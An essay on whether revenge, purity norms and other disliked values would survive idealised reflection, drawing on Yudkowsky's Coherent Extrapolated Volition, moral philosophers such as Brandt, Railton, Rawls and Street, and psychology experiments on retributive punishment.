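# Would revenge, purity norms and other disliked values survive if people knew more and thought better?

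## The claim and where it comes from

Writers on ethics and artificial intelligence use "extrapolation" to mean working out what a person would value if they knew more, reasoned better, knew themselves better and had time to reflect. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work about AI alignment, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family. They give up the wish after a long talk with a friend about what revenge does to civilisations in the long run. Another example concerns self-knowledge. A campaigner wants the law to ban green shoes and sincerely believes this comes from goodness of heart. The campaigner then reads a printout of their own emotions, finds a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and changes their mind.

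Some writers expect that most objectionable values would disappear if people knew more and thought better. They think people cling to revenge (harm returned for harm, by the injured party or on their behalf) because they lack information, stop thinking too early or misread their own motives. They say the same of purity norms, the rules that condemn an act as degrading, defiling or unnatural even when it seems to harm no one. Better-informed people would either drop such values or find that these had served some more widely shared value all along. Other writers answer that these are values like any other, and that plenty of people would keep them. A "disliked value" here is one that many people sincerely hold and that those who discuss extrapolation tend to find objectionable, rightly or not.

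### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known version of the idea appeared in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), published in 2004 by the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humans would agree in wanting if they knew more and thought better. He presented the proposal as provisional and said he might scrap it within a year.

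In Yudkowsky's first example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A while his "volition" is for box B, and gives several reasons why handing over box A would not help. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it and would wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and picked A only because of a guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

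In philosophy, an instrumental value is something a person values for what they believe it will bring about, and a terminal value is something they value for its own sake. For Fred, box A has only instrumental value, and the diamond is assumed to be terminal. Correcting his belief about the boxes changes which box he wants but not his desire for the diamond. This sort of extrapolation is uncontroversial. Much of the argument about revenge is over whether people value it instrumentally, like the box, or terminally, like the diamond.

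Yudkowsky builds on the example of the boxes to give a fuller definition with four parts. Extrapolated people know more and think faster than we do. They also come closer to their own ideals of themselves, and they have "grown up farther together". Fred's diamond is a case of knowing more. For thinking faster, which he uses to cover thinking smarter as well, he imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. Being more the people we wished we were takes account of people's wishes about their own wishes. Yudkowsky includes growing up farther together because real people shape one another, and he argues that it would therefore be wrong to extrapolate a person who makes every decision alone in a padded cell. He also wanted the result to include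 the social forces that contribute to "niceness".

More knowledge and faster thought sound like improvements to any reasoner, whatever they care about, but a wish to be a better person, or the influence of nicer company, already has moral content. Someone who predicts that revenge would disappear under extrapolation could therefore mean that information alone would eliminate it, or that it would disappear once the avenger's hopes of becoming kinder had taken effect. The second prediction is much easier to defend, but we learn less from it about whether revenge rests on a mistake.

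Arbital lists three directions for extrapolating a single person's values: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge along with some increase in self-control. The talk about the Capulets supplies facts and arguments, and the printout supplies self-knowledge. These extrapolations don't predict what people will come to think. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a companion entry on the AI proposal, points out that people a thousand years from now might all have accidentally blissed themselves out while tinkering with their brains. Their contentment would not be evidence that they had learned anything about value. Which changes count as improvements is a separate problem, and philosophers have rival accounts of it.

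Yudkowsky also introduced three measures of how far anyone should trust an extrapolation. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute today. A would-be avenger has a lot of spread if he would forgive after one likely conversation but seek revenge after another.

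You are muddled when you contradict yourself, as when you would refuse a banana if given one but complain indignantly if not. Fred, who thinks a diamond is in box A, is more seriously muddled if he refuses to consider that it might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if it is, yet would be bewildered to find box A empty. An avenger is muddled in the same way if he refuses to hear that he may have the wrong culprit but would be appalled to learn that he had killed an innocent man.

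Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible, which Yudkowsky distinguishes from finding it outrageous.

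Yudkowsky warned that people trying to help a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only a short distance, because people extrapolate badly and have an evolved tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky exempts a suitably designed AI from this rule because he thinks different precautions apply to it. He does not exempt politicians, and there seems to be little reason to exempt essayists. Anyone who claims that a living community would abandon its purity norms on reflection is also a human extrapolating other people's wishes, usually well past the point where those people would agree.

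### Fred and Steve

In the example of the boxes, extrapolation corrects a mistake about means. Yudkowsky's other main example is about a wish to do harm, which extrapolation corrects in a different way.

Fred has decided to kill Steve. He says that Steve hurts other people and somebody has to stop him. Suppose an AI can look inside Fred's mind, which no human adviser can do. It finds that Fred believes, at least in words, that hatred is never a proper reason to kill. It also finds that he hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one, an idea from the worldview of his home islands. The AI then predicts that as Fred grows, his wish to be free of hatred will deepen, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. Next it traces the history of his thinking and finds that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his talk of protecting others is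 rationalisation. Finally, it works out that if Fred's hatred diminished, he would reject the plan and look back on his earlier self with horror.

Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and classifies this as a medium-distance result. He suspects that if people could routinely modify their own minds, we would treat Fred's predictable regret just like his regret over the empty box.

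This argument hardly depends on facts about Steve, who may well hurt other people. Fred's wish to hate less, which is growing and which he endorses, removes his wish to kill. Yudkowsky uses "human" for what we are and "humane" for what, being human, we wish we were. His definition also lets such wishes affect the result in a second way, because the AI must check whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what Fred wants.

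In a variant of the story, a young man of the Montague family despises himself as a coward. His ideal is the loyal son who avenges his father, and this ideal too would strengthen with age. The same steps of extrapolation that saved Steve would reduce the young man's timidity, and he would kill a Capulet and be ashamed of having waited so long. Fred's case therefore shows how a wish to do harm can disappear when a stronger and better-endorsed wish opposes it, but not how many avengers have such an opposing wish. Yudkowsky guessed that most people do long to be better in the relevant sense, and thought the longing looked culturally universal, but he explicitly called this guess worthless as reasoning.

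### Four claims in one

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham developed with colleagues, offers a way to classify the deeper values that a disliked value might serve. It distinguishes concerns about harm and fairness, which protect individuals, from concerns about loyalty, authority and purity, which bind groups together. Most of the values that critics hope will disappear draw on the group-binding concerns. Purity norms do so by definition. Revenge is mixed, since the avenger may care about loyalty to kin and also about a rough sort of fairness, in which those who inflict suffering should suffer in return.

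In these terms, the hopeful view is often that the group-binding concerns serve the individual-protecting ones, as when a food taboo once kept people from getting ill or a code of vengeance kept families safe where no court would. The theory describes what people moralise about now and does not predict what they would moralise about after extrapolation. A person may value a purity norm for its own sake, whatever it did for their ancestors.

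To dissolve, for a value, is to stop counting as a value in its own right under extrapolation, because the person drops it or because it turns out to serve another value. People who say that disliked values would dissolve usually run together four claims:

- Loss: someone who knew more and thought better would no longer hold the disliked value as a value in its own right.
- Depth: what remains is a deeper value that the disliked one had served.
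- Convergence: different people arrive at the same deeper values.
- Selectivity: disliked values go, while the values that the speaker approves of stay.

Each can fail while others hold. In the Capulet example, the would-be avenger learns what feuds do to societies and changes course, but the text leaves the reason open. Perhaps revenge was only a means to safety, in which case the desire for it is gone. Or perhaps the avenger still thinks that the Capulets ought to suffer but has decided that revenge would do too much harm, in which case the value is intact but outweighed. If offered a private, undetectable revenge with no effect on civilisation, this second avenger would take it. A change of behaviour after a good argument fits both explanations, so it cannot establish that the value has been lost without a further test of this kind.

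A disliked value can also disappear without revealing a deeper one. When the campaigner against green shoes sees the printout, bitterness explains the campaign, and there need be no nobler purpose behind it. Fred's wish to kill Steve is lost in the same way. The wish came from hatred, the protective motive was a cover story, and Yudkowsky does not suggest that the hatred secretly served love. These two cases, which are among the clearest in the literature, don't support the view that every disliked value conceals a respectable one.

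Even if every avenger wants revenge for the sake of some deeper value, those values may differ. One may want to keep the family safe, another to defend its honour, and a third may feel that the living owe something to the dead. All three might abandon the feud on learning its consequences and still disagree about what matters, and some onlookers would find honour nearly as objectionable as revenge. People share most of their psychology, which is some reason to expect agreement, but the same emotions can produce quite different ideals. And if people did come to agree after long reflection, they might agree that wrongdoers deserve to suffer.

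The absence of revenge from CEV's output would not prove that people's values had converged. Yudkowsky expects mutual hatreds to cancel when the AI combines people's wishes, since the wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis oppose each other. A hatred could then have no influence on the outcome even though everyone who felt it still does.

People readily assume selectivity, the claim that the values they dislike would fail and the ones they approve of would survive, but Yudkowsky's own writings count against it. In an example from Arbital's entry on CEV, ancient Greeks programming their own values directly into a superintelligence would have chosen glorious death in combat. If they had instead set up an extrapolation and looked at the result, they would have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in it. A value they approved of would have failed to survive.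 The 2004 paper has a similar passage about Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000, in which even most abolitionists recoil from marriage between black and white people. Yudkowsky thinks something in a good future is guaranteed to horrify us too. He lists keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school among the present-day practices that later generations might class as crimes. Someone who relies on extrapolation to find their own errors cannot know beforehand that their favourite values will survive it.

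### The objection that these are simply values

Phil Goetz, who had written a series of criticisms of such plans, rejected the hopeful view in 2012. He asserted that most people alive think that women should not have full rights and that gay people deserve death or at least severe persecution. He argued that these attitudes are values, not unfinished views that more information would complete. As evidence, he said that opponents of gay marriage make it plain that they directly value a world in which gay couples cannot marry, and are not calculating the long-run effects on society. He concluded that people horrified by such values should stop trying to preserve human values.

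Goetz gave no figures for his claim about the majority, but his argument does not depend on it, since a large minority would raise the same problem. A weaker step is inferring people's reasons from what they say about them. Fred said that he was protecting others, but he was wrong about himself. Someone who says that they value a rule for its own sake may be making the opposite mistake. People can also rely on beliefs without calculating consequences. A man might keep a promise to his dead brother without thinking about the results, but stop if he learned that he had never made the promise.

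The first reply to Goetz relies on that gap. Many people oppose gay marriage at least partly because they believe God commands them to. If no such god exists, a person who knew everything relevant would know that and would lose this reason. The false belief would then be about what a deeper value, obedience to God, requires, rather than about a means to an end, as with Fred's boxes.

The reply depends on religion being false, which those who offer it tend to treat as settled, though believers would treat the opposite as settled. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who agree to extrapolate the values of all humanity, because they fear their own mistakes and expect that everyone would accept Islam if they knew enough. He hopes the programmers will not look at the result in advance and discover "that we'll all end up as atheists". Believers and atheists can accept the same procedure because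 each group is confident that the result will support its view.

Even if the religious belief is false, the effect of giving it up depends on how it is connected to the attitude. If people condemn homosexuality because they think God forbids it, the condemnation should weaken when the belief goes. If they think God forbids it because they already find it repellent, the doctrine serves to justify their disgust, as Fred's talk of protecting others served to justify his hatred. Without the doctrine, the disgust would remain and need a new justification. Both patterns probably occur, sometimes in the same person. Where the condemnation did depend on the belief, people would lose it without uncovering much of a deeper value, because obedience to a god who does not exist is hardly a deeper value that everyone could share.

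Yudkowsky never claimed that extrapolation must remove bad values. In his 2004 paper, he asks what would follow if only 20% of people cared about niceness even after extrapolation, and he calls this "a real possibility" under his account of CEV. The later Arbital entry describes a case in which 90% of humanity, under any reasonable extrapolation, would endorse a world where they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. A defender of CEV can therefore accept much of what Goetz said about particular values and dispute only how common such cases are.

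Fred's story raises another difficulty for the religious reply. Fred's hope of freedom from hatred came with a myth about celestial beings, and Yudkowsky stipulates that the hope keeps growing after Fred realizes the myth is false. Otherwise, the wish that saves Steve would vanish along with the false belief. But if a wish to hate less can outlive the religious story that came with it, so can a wish to see the guilty suffer or to keep the community pure.

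## Choosing what counts as extrapolation

Fred gives up killing Steve because Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's wish to be free of hatred will keep growing. The story would have ended differently if he had stipulated that Fred's anger would keep growing instead. We have to specify what extrapolation puts a person through before we can ask whether a value survives it. Philosophers have proposed several procedures, and the same person can end up wanting different things depending on which one is used.

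Tomas, an invented example, comes from a district where families answer one killing with another. A neighbour shot his brother dead in a quarrel over grazing land. Nobody doubts who did it, and Tomas wants to kill the neighbour. Real people from honour cultures may not react as he does.

Suppose Tomas learns that most revenge killings in his district led to another killing, and that the next victim was usually a son. His wish for revenge weakens, because he wanted it partly to make others afraid to attack his family, and he now knows that revenge is a poor way to do that.

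Suppose instead that he watches a recording of the killing. He learns almost nothing new, but he hears his brother plead and sees the neighbour walk off laughing. His wish for revenge gets stronger, because vivid images strengthen whatever feelings they evoke, and these evoke grief and loyalty. A recording of the neighbour playing with his children might have weakened it.

Or suppose he becomes more like the man he wishes he were. His ideal, like the young Montague's, is the loyal avenger, so he loses the fear that held him back and goes through with the killing.

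Each of these changes counts as extrapolation under at least one serious account. A writer who gave Tomas only the facts about feuds would conclude that he wanted revenge out of ignorance, while one who gave him only the recording would conclude that he had wanted it too little.

### What each procedure does to Tomas

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the moral philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they bear on the desire. The facts come from the science and public evidence of the day, and nobody may praise or scold the person or use moral language. Brandt thought that people acquire many desires by association, much as animals do in conditioning experiments, and that such desires fade when experience keeps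 contradicting the association. He was suspicious of desires that came from false beliefs, other people's attitudes, a few atypical experiences or childhood deprivation.

Tomas may have learned to admire avengers because his uncles praised them. If so, his admiration could fade as he repeatedly pictures what became of the avengers. But his grief for his brother doesn't come from a mistaken association, so the therapy might not weaken the wish for revenge that grows out of it. Brandt accepted that some desires would survive the therapy and counted these as rational, because facts and logic had already influenced them as much as they could. His procedure has no moral filter, so it can't guarantee that any particular disliked value will disappear.

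Vivid attention to true facts can also change a desire without exposing any mistake. Critics of Brandt point out that a diner who dwells on what is happening inside everyone's stomach may lose the wish to eat in company. Similarly, someone who vividly pictures the bodily details of an act that already disgusts them may condemn it more firmly, which would strengthen a purity norm.

In papers published in 1986, Peter Railton instead treated a person's fully informed self as an adviser. He identified the person's good with what this adviser, making no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

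The switch to advice answers one common complaint about extrapolation. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online essay, argues that knowledge changes the wants it is supposed to reveal, since someone who already knows a film won't want to watch it. A commenter replies that the extrapolated person can recommend the film without wanting to see it again. Michael Smith, another moral philosopher, used a case from Gary Watson that is closer to revenge. A squash player who has just lost badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were calm, he would walk over and shake hands, but his calm self would advise his furious self to leave the court, because the furious man will hit his opponent if he gets near him.

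Tomas's adviser might likewise tell him to move to another town while still thinking that the neighbour ought to die. Railton's test concerns Tomas's own good, and revenge could be bad for Tomas while remaining one of his terminal values. Railton used another standard for moral questions. *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, an essay on what moral words mean, says he defines the "best" economic system as the one that a fully informed and instrumentally rational agent would approve of when asking how to produce the most good overall. This standard counts the neighbour's good as well as Tomas's, so it weighs against revenge before Tomas does any reflecting.

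Smith made a stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that a person has a reason to do something if they would want it done if they were fully rational, meaning that they had no false beliefs, had every relevant true belief, and had made their desires coherent and unified. He also argued that talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would converge on wanting the same things done in the same circumstances. If they wouldn't, there are no such reasons. Smith was fairly hopeful that they would, because argument had already helped to settle some bitter moral disputes, such as the one over slavery.

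If Smith is right, Tomas and a pacifist can't both have finished thinking. But we can't tell from his account which of them will change their mind, and they might both conclude that murderers deserve to die. If Tomas has heard every argument and still wants revenge, a critic can always say that he isn't fully rational yet, but if that reply is always allowed, no observation could count against convergence. Arbital rejects the idea that a valid moral argument must be able to persuade every good reasoner. A machine that cared only about making paperclips could understand all our moral arguments and go on making paperclips. On that view, agreement among humans would depend on how alike their minds are, which we have to find out.

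In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls started from judgements rather than desires. He asked people to begin with the judgements about justice that they make confidently, leaving out those they make when they are upset, frightened or likely to gain. They then look for principles that fit these judgements, and revise either until the two agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In the "wide" version, people also consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

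Rawls's method leaves out whatever Tomas thought on the night of the funeral. If he calmly believes a year later that the killer deserves to die, the method includes that belief, and he can reject principles that conflict with it. Suppose he also believes that nobody should die for a cousin's crime and that people judge badly in their own quarrels. He could reconcile these beliefs by letting a court decide and punishing only the guilty man. Revenge would then have become retribution, punishment given because it is deserved, but he would still think the killer should suffer. He could also drop that thought to get a simpler set of principles, and Rawls's method has no rule for how much simplicity should count.

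Yudkowsky adds people's wishes about their own wishes. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend this family of theories for advanced AI and give examples of such wishes. Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. Most readers will approve of both wishes, but fewer will approve of Tomas's wish to be a braver avenger. Tomas may also admire a grandfather who ended a feud through forgiveness, and wish to be like him. Someone would then have to choose between Tomas's two ideals before the extrapolation could start.

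### Can anyone know enough to judge?

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that there could be a fully informed adviser. To compare lives, the adviser has to know what each one is like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. Part of what it is like to live in a closed religious community, such as the Amish, may be never having known anything else, and an adviser who remembers other ways of life can't have that experience. The adviser could try the lives one at a time, forget each before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel saw no reason to expect that someone in that extraordinary condition would compare the lives fairly.

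This matters for disliked values because many of them belong to closed ways of life. Tomas's adviser would need to know how it feels never to have doubted the duty to avenge a brother, and also how it feels to live in a city where people know of feuds only from reading. Living in the city may end his certainty about the duty, in which case he will have left the honour culture before he is asked to judge it.

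Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What people take from an experience depends on their character, so a person who could appreciate every possible life would need a very different character from the one they started with. It is then unclear why the original person should care what this changed person wants for them.

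Defenders can reply that an adviser needs only the information relevant to the choice at hand, and can compare two lives at a time. This reply works well for Lonnie, whose adviser needs a little medical knowledge and can otherwise stay the same, but less well for Tomas, who is partly choosing which way of life to belong to when he decides what to do about his brother's killer.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) takes the worry about strangers further. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines running computations no human could understand. This "galaxy Joe" warns that it would be a terrible mistake to create a world of happy puppies instead. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious or may have gone badly wrong, and Carlsmith can't find anything that settles which.

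The result of even a modest extrapolation can depend on the order in which someone learns things. Suppose Tomas learns the facts about feuds first and promises the neighbour's family that he will keep the peace. When he later sees the recording, he is already bound by that promise. If he sees the recording first, he may take the same facts as a reason to make sure that nobody in the other family is left to retaliate. Both versions of Tomas end up with the same information. Carlsmith thinks this kind of path dependence may well persist under idealisation, since so much in ordinary life depends on whom we happen to meet and what we happen to read.

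The natural reply is to try many orders. If Tomas gave up revenge in 95 out of 100, we could reasonably say that he would give it up on reflection. If he gave it up in only 55, we should say that his values don't determine the answer. Yudkowsky calls this a large spread.

Extrapolation also requires deciding which influences to allow. Arbital's proposal would exclude anything that changes a person's mind without being a valid argument, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain, and would draw the line using conditions that we ourselves endorse. Carlsmith considers a more definite test, under which an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, like an orator who can convince you of anything. But he notes that people become attached to their home towns and families in much this way. If Tomas had been born next door, he would have loved the neighbour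 as a brother. Ruling out such influences would remove his loyalty to his brother along with his wish for revenge.

### The coherent Caligula

Even an extrapolation with a perfect adviser and no order effects may leave a terrible value in place. In 1999 Allan Gibbard described an "ideally coherent Caligula", an imaginary man named after the Roman emperor. His only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has all the facts and reasons without error, his desires don't conflict, and he has no wish to be kinder. His knowledge only makes him a more effective torturer. Brandt's therapy wouldn't change him, because he has nothing to unlearn, and a perfect adviser who shared his aim would urge him on.

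Many philosophers think that if a theory implies Caligula makes no mistake, something is wrong with the theory. Sharon Street, who holds that a person's reasons depend on what follows from their own values, defended such characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pleasure and pain except on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on another day. Street thinks we find these characters irrational because we haven't imagined them properly, and she asks what the man's life would be like. If he starts to mind the agony when Tuesday begins at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, accepts that such changes complicate the case but argues that she has missed another way to understand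 it.

Street treats Caligula similarly. People picture a cruel human being who suppresses some pity and has some need for friends, and a person like that probably is making a mistake by his own standards. A truly coherent Caligula would have no pity and no need for friends, and would be more like an alien than a human being. Street thinks that once we imagine him that way, it is less shocking that he has reason to do what he does, and we still have every reason to stop him.

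We might also want to say that Caligula is wrong. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, defends a version of Street's view and argues that it can allow this if combined with a theory of language called non-indexical contextualism. Roughly, "Caligula ought to stop" makes the same claim whoever says it, but its truth depends on the speaker's values. Caligula's critics can then contradict him without showing that he reasoned badly.

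Tomas is very different from Caligula. He loves people, fears for his sons and half admires his grandfather, so an argument against revenge can appeal to much that he already cares about. But Caligula shows that knowledge and consistency don't by themselves remove a wish to harm.

### Who picks the procedure?

Carlsmith questions the view that a thing is valuable for you because an idealised version of you would value it, which had been roughly his own best guess about ethics. He begins by imagining a robot whose goal is written in a particular slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot smarter and check that its goal hadn't changed. Humans have no such slot. Our beliefs, desires and habits are tangled together, so we can't specify a procedure that improves everything except our values. On the view he questions, our values are whatever the procedure produces.

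Carlsmith gives eight examples of people whom idealisation is supposed to correct, and thinks that only one of them, Alfred, is plainly making a mistake about means. Alfred looks after what he thinks is a puppy but is actually a simple, unconscious robot, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. The other examples involve inner conflicts, vivid imagination or the discovery of an unflattering motive. Carlsmith suspects that the whole approach is appealing partly because of cases like Alfred's.

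On one view, nobody has to choose how to idealise the others, because the facts settle it. Carlsmith finds full information the most plausible standard of this sort, but knowing all the facts doesn't settle a conflict between two things a person values for their own sake. Most accounts therefore add empathy, calm or freedom from bias, and he asks why those and not others: "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?"

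Another answer is that each person's present attitudes determine how their values should be extrapolated. Carlsmith's Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people would give the second desire priority, but both are desires, and it isn't obvious why a desire about another desire should take priority. People may also have conflicting attitudes about how they want to be idealised, as Tomas does. And if people's present attitudes determine the procedure, they can't be wrong about it.

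Letting the idealised person choose what counts as extrapolation doesn't help, because he may endorse whatever process changed him. A man brainwashed into loving paperclips may believe the brainwashing showed him the truth. Likewise, Tomas would be grateful for the facts about feuds if they had made him peaceful, and for the recording if it had led him to kill the neighbour. *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* describes a similar worry about defining the truth as whatever an inquiry finally concludes. Such an inquiry could veer towards maximising bricks, and if it kept going, maximising bricks would be the right answer by definition.

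Carlsmith considers two replies. One is that most reasonable procedures may lead to much the same place. The other is that they may not, but we can tolerate some vagueness, as we do about who counts as bald. He thinks the second reply has some force, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats, however much they disagreed about other things. A commenter on the essay suggests taking small steps, each of which the person at the previous step would approve, and Carlsmith likes this as a practical guide. He ends up treating idealised selves as advisers we can choose to ignore.

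A judge can therefore build the answer into the procedure without noticing. If the procedure counts reduced hatred as an improvement, it will remove many wishes for revenge, because hatred is a large part of what makes people want revenge. We will then learn only that people who hate less want less revenge. Tomas's uncles could do the same with reduced fear. Rawls's rule against judgements made when upset has a similar but milder effect.

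Muehlhauser and Helm suggest an approach that looks more neutral, based on neuroscientists' distinction between a habit-like system in the brain, which repeats whatever worked before, and a deliberate system, which plans towards goals. They propose that a person's real values may lie in the deliberate system, because on reflection we wouldn't endorse the "blind" and "stupid" choices of the other. This might rule out the impulse behind a punch thrown in a bar. But Tomas has been planning for a year, so his desire for revenge may well come from the deliberate system, and his reluctance to pull the trigger may come from habit.

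Education can also change what people care about while appearing only to inform them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of someone who cooperates with others until they study game theory and learn that they can gain more by betraying them. A commenter replies that game theory gives someone who cares how others fare no reason to betray them, and that a student who thinks otherwise is confused. If Tomas studied feuds only through tables of deaths and costs, he might similarly stop mentioning what he owes his brother because the tables have no column for it.

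Defenders of calm reflection have good reason to distrust anger, because angry people get facts wrong. They blame the wrong man or underestimate the consequences. But a judge can correct those errors without removing the anger. If Tomas is angry, has all the facts right and still wants revenge, his anger didn't produce that desire by misleading him about the facts. The judge may still prefer a calmer Tomas, but should say that this is a preference.

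### What to write down first

Before testing a disliked value, a judge should write down:

- Whether the extrapolated person reports their own wants or advises their present self, and about exactly which act. Tomas might refuse to kill the neighbour and still be glad to hear that he had died in pain.
- Which facts the person learns, and how vividly. If Tomas watches his brother die, he should also see what his revenge would do to the neighbour's children.
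- Which arguments and experiences count as legitimate, how many orders to consider, and how much agreement between them is enough.
- What happens to the person's emotions. A procedure that reduces anger but leaves pity and fear as they were needs a reason for the difference.
- Whether wishes about wishes count, whether they can overrule other wishes, and what happens when they conflict.
- How far the extrapolation goes, from a week's thought to a galaxy-sized brain, and whether the present person has to recognise the result as their own.

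Nobody can put Tomas through most of this, so a judge has to rely on studies of people who have changed in smaller ways. The list helps the judge decide which studies are relevant. An experiment in which people calm down before they judge a crime tests a procedure that removes anger. It can't show what the same people would think if they stayed angry and knew more.

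## Testing revenge and deserved punishment

If Tomas would pay to make his neighbour suffer in secret, with no effect on what anyone did afterwards, he must want something besides safety. Psychologists have run similar tests, using small sums of money or imaginary crimes rather than a brother's death. Most of the tests compared retribution with two useful purposes of punishment: deterrence (discouraging future crimes through fear of punishment) and incapacitation (locking up dangerous people so that they can't commit more crimes).

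### Which facts change the sentence

Asking people why they punish reveals little, because they tend to agree with every justification they hear. *Why Do We Punish?* (Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, 2002) instead examined which facts about a crime changed the sentence people gave. (This is Kevin Carlsmith, the psychologist, not Joe Carlsmith, who wrote about the galaxy-sized self.) Someone who punishes to deter should be harsher when a crime is hard to detect, since a heavy penalty has to make up for the small risk of getting caught, and when the case will get a lot of publicity, since more potential criminals will hear about it. Someone who punishes to give offenders what they deserve should ignore both facts and care about the harm done and the offender's motive.

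In the first study, 336 Princeton students each read about one crime and recommended a punishment. In one version, some read about a man who embezzled money from his employer and others about a man who illegally dumped toxic waste to raise his profits. In another, every offender embezzled, but some spent the money on gambling debts and an extravagant lifestyle while others gave it to the company's underpaid workers overseas. The researchers also varied how easy the crime was to detect or how much publicity it would get. On a seven-point severity scale, the recommended punishments averaged 4.1 (several months in jail) for the less blameworthy offenders and 5.4 (slightly more than a year) for the others. Ease of detection and publicity made no measurable difference.

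A second study, of 329 students, gave the same result. These students had noticed which crimes were hard to detect but didn't use the information. Ninety-six of them then sentenced the offender twice more, once according to desert and once according to deterrence. Their desert sentences were almost exactly the same as their original ones, while their deterrence sentences were harsher, however easy the crime was to detect. In a third study, 351 students decided how much a company should spend on catching an embezzler and on preventing similar crimes. They favoured prevention, but they wanted more of it when the embezzler's motive was selfish and not when the crime was hard to detect.

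Carlsmith and colleagues have some evidence against the possibility that these students wanted to deter crime but went about it badly. In a separate check, 68% of 117 students correctly said that the detection rate matters to deterrence. The researchers also told 138 other students plainly either that a crime was becoming more common or that its frequency was stable. Hearing that it was becoming more common led only 5% more of them to raise the sentence, while hearing that the crime now did more harm led 21% more to do so.

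Goodwin and Benforado (2015) raised a harder problem, which Rehren and Zisman (2022) discuss in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*. Features such as the amount of harm are supposed to reveal a concern with desert, but they may matter to deterrence too, because a society gains more from preventing serious crimes. The embezzlement stories avoid part of this problem, since the crime is the same and only the motive differs. But a selfish embezzler might still seem more likely to do it again.

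Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) had already examined that possibility in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* by varying how serious an offence was and how likely the offender was to commit another. The sentences people chose depended only on seriousness, except when a brain tumour had caused the offender's violence. People then wanted to confine him to prevent further harm, rather than sentence him according to what he deserved. So whether people sentence by desert depends on what they believe about why the offender acted, and better information could change that belief.

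People also seem not to know how much desert influences them. In *On Justifying Punishment*, Carlsmith (2008) asked 133 people to sentence offenders and explain their decisions. The sentences followed desert but didn't correlate with the explanations. Another 125 people rated deterrent laws as fair in the abstract, then often rejected the results when they saw the laws applied. One example was a school policy of expelling any pupil who broke the drug rules, whatever the drug and however small the amount.

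This is a problem for the hopeful view. Like Fred, who talked of protecting others, the people in these studies gave a socially useful reason for punishing but acted on a different one. If people wanted deserved punishment because they cared about future victims, we would expect to find that concern behind their talk of desert. Carlsmith found something closer to the reverse, a desire for deserved punishment behind talk of social benefits.

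Later researchers have mostly confirmed the pattern. *What Drives Second- and Third-Party Punishment?* (2022), the editorial to a journal issue on the subject, introduces nine preregistered studies. A pooled analysis of eight of them found a small to medium effect in favour of desert. In one of the studies, children of about nine rated retributive and useful punishments as equally appropriate, which suggests that adults may have learned to put desert first. Every sample came from a Western country.

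One of the nine also tested whether people favor desert only because they answer too quickly. Rehren and Zisman had 342 British adults choose five facts to learn about a crime before sentencing the offender. Each purpose of punishment could score up to 15 points, with more points for facts chosen earlier. Desert scored 9.2 on average, incapacitation 5.6 and deterrence 0.25. Among people told to think carefully about each choice, desert scored 8.9, which was not a significant change. But the instructions added only about four seconds per choice, so the study tested only a small increase in reflection.

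### Punishment in secret

In *Punishment Without Reason* (2012), Aharoni and Fridlund tried to remove every useful reason for punishment. In one of their experiments, which Rehren and Zisman describe, 47 participants read about a crime for which punishment would achieve very little, recommended a punishment, and then had to defend it. Whenever someone mentioned a useful effect, the researchers reminded them that it didn't apply. Most participants admitted that no useful reason applied and couldn't give any other reason, but still recommended punishment.

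The participants who were stumped may have valued deserved punishment for its own sake and had nothing further to say. They may also have doubted that punishment could be as useless as the story stipulated. Rehren and Zisman point out that the study was small and exploratory, and that some participants weren't stumped.

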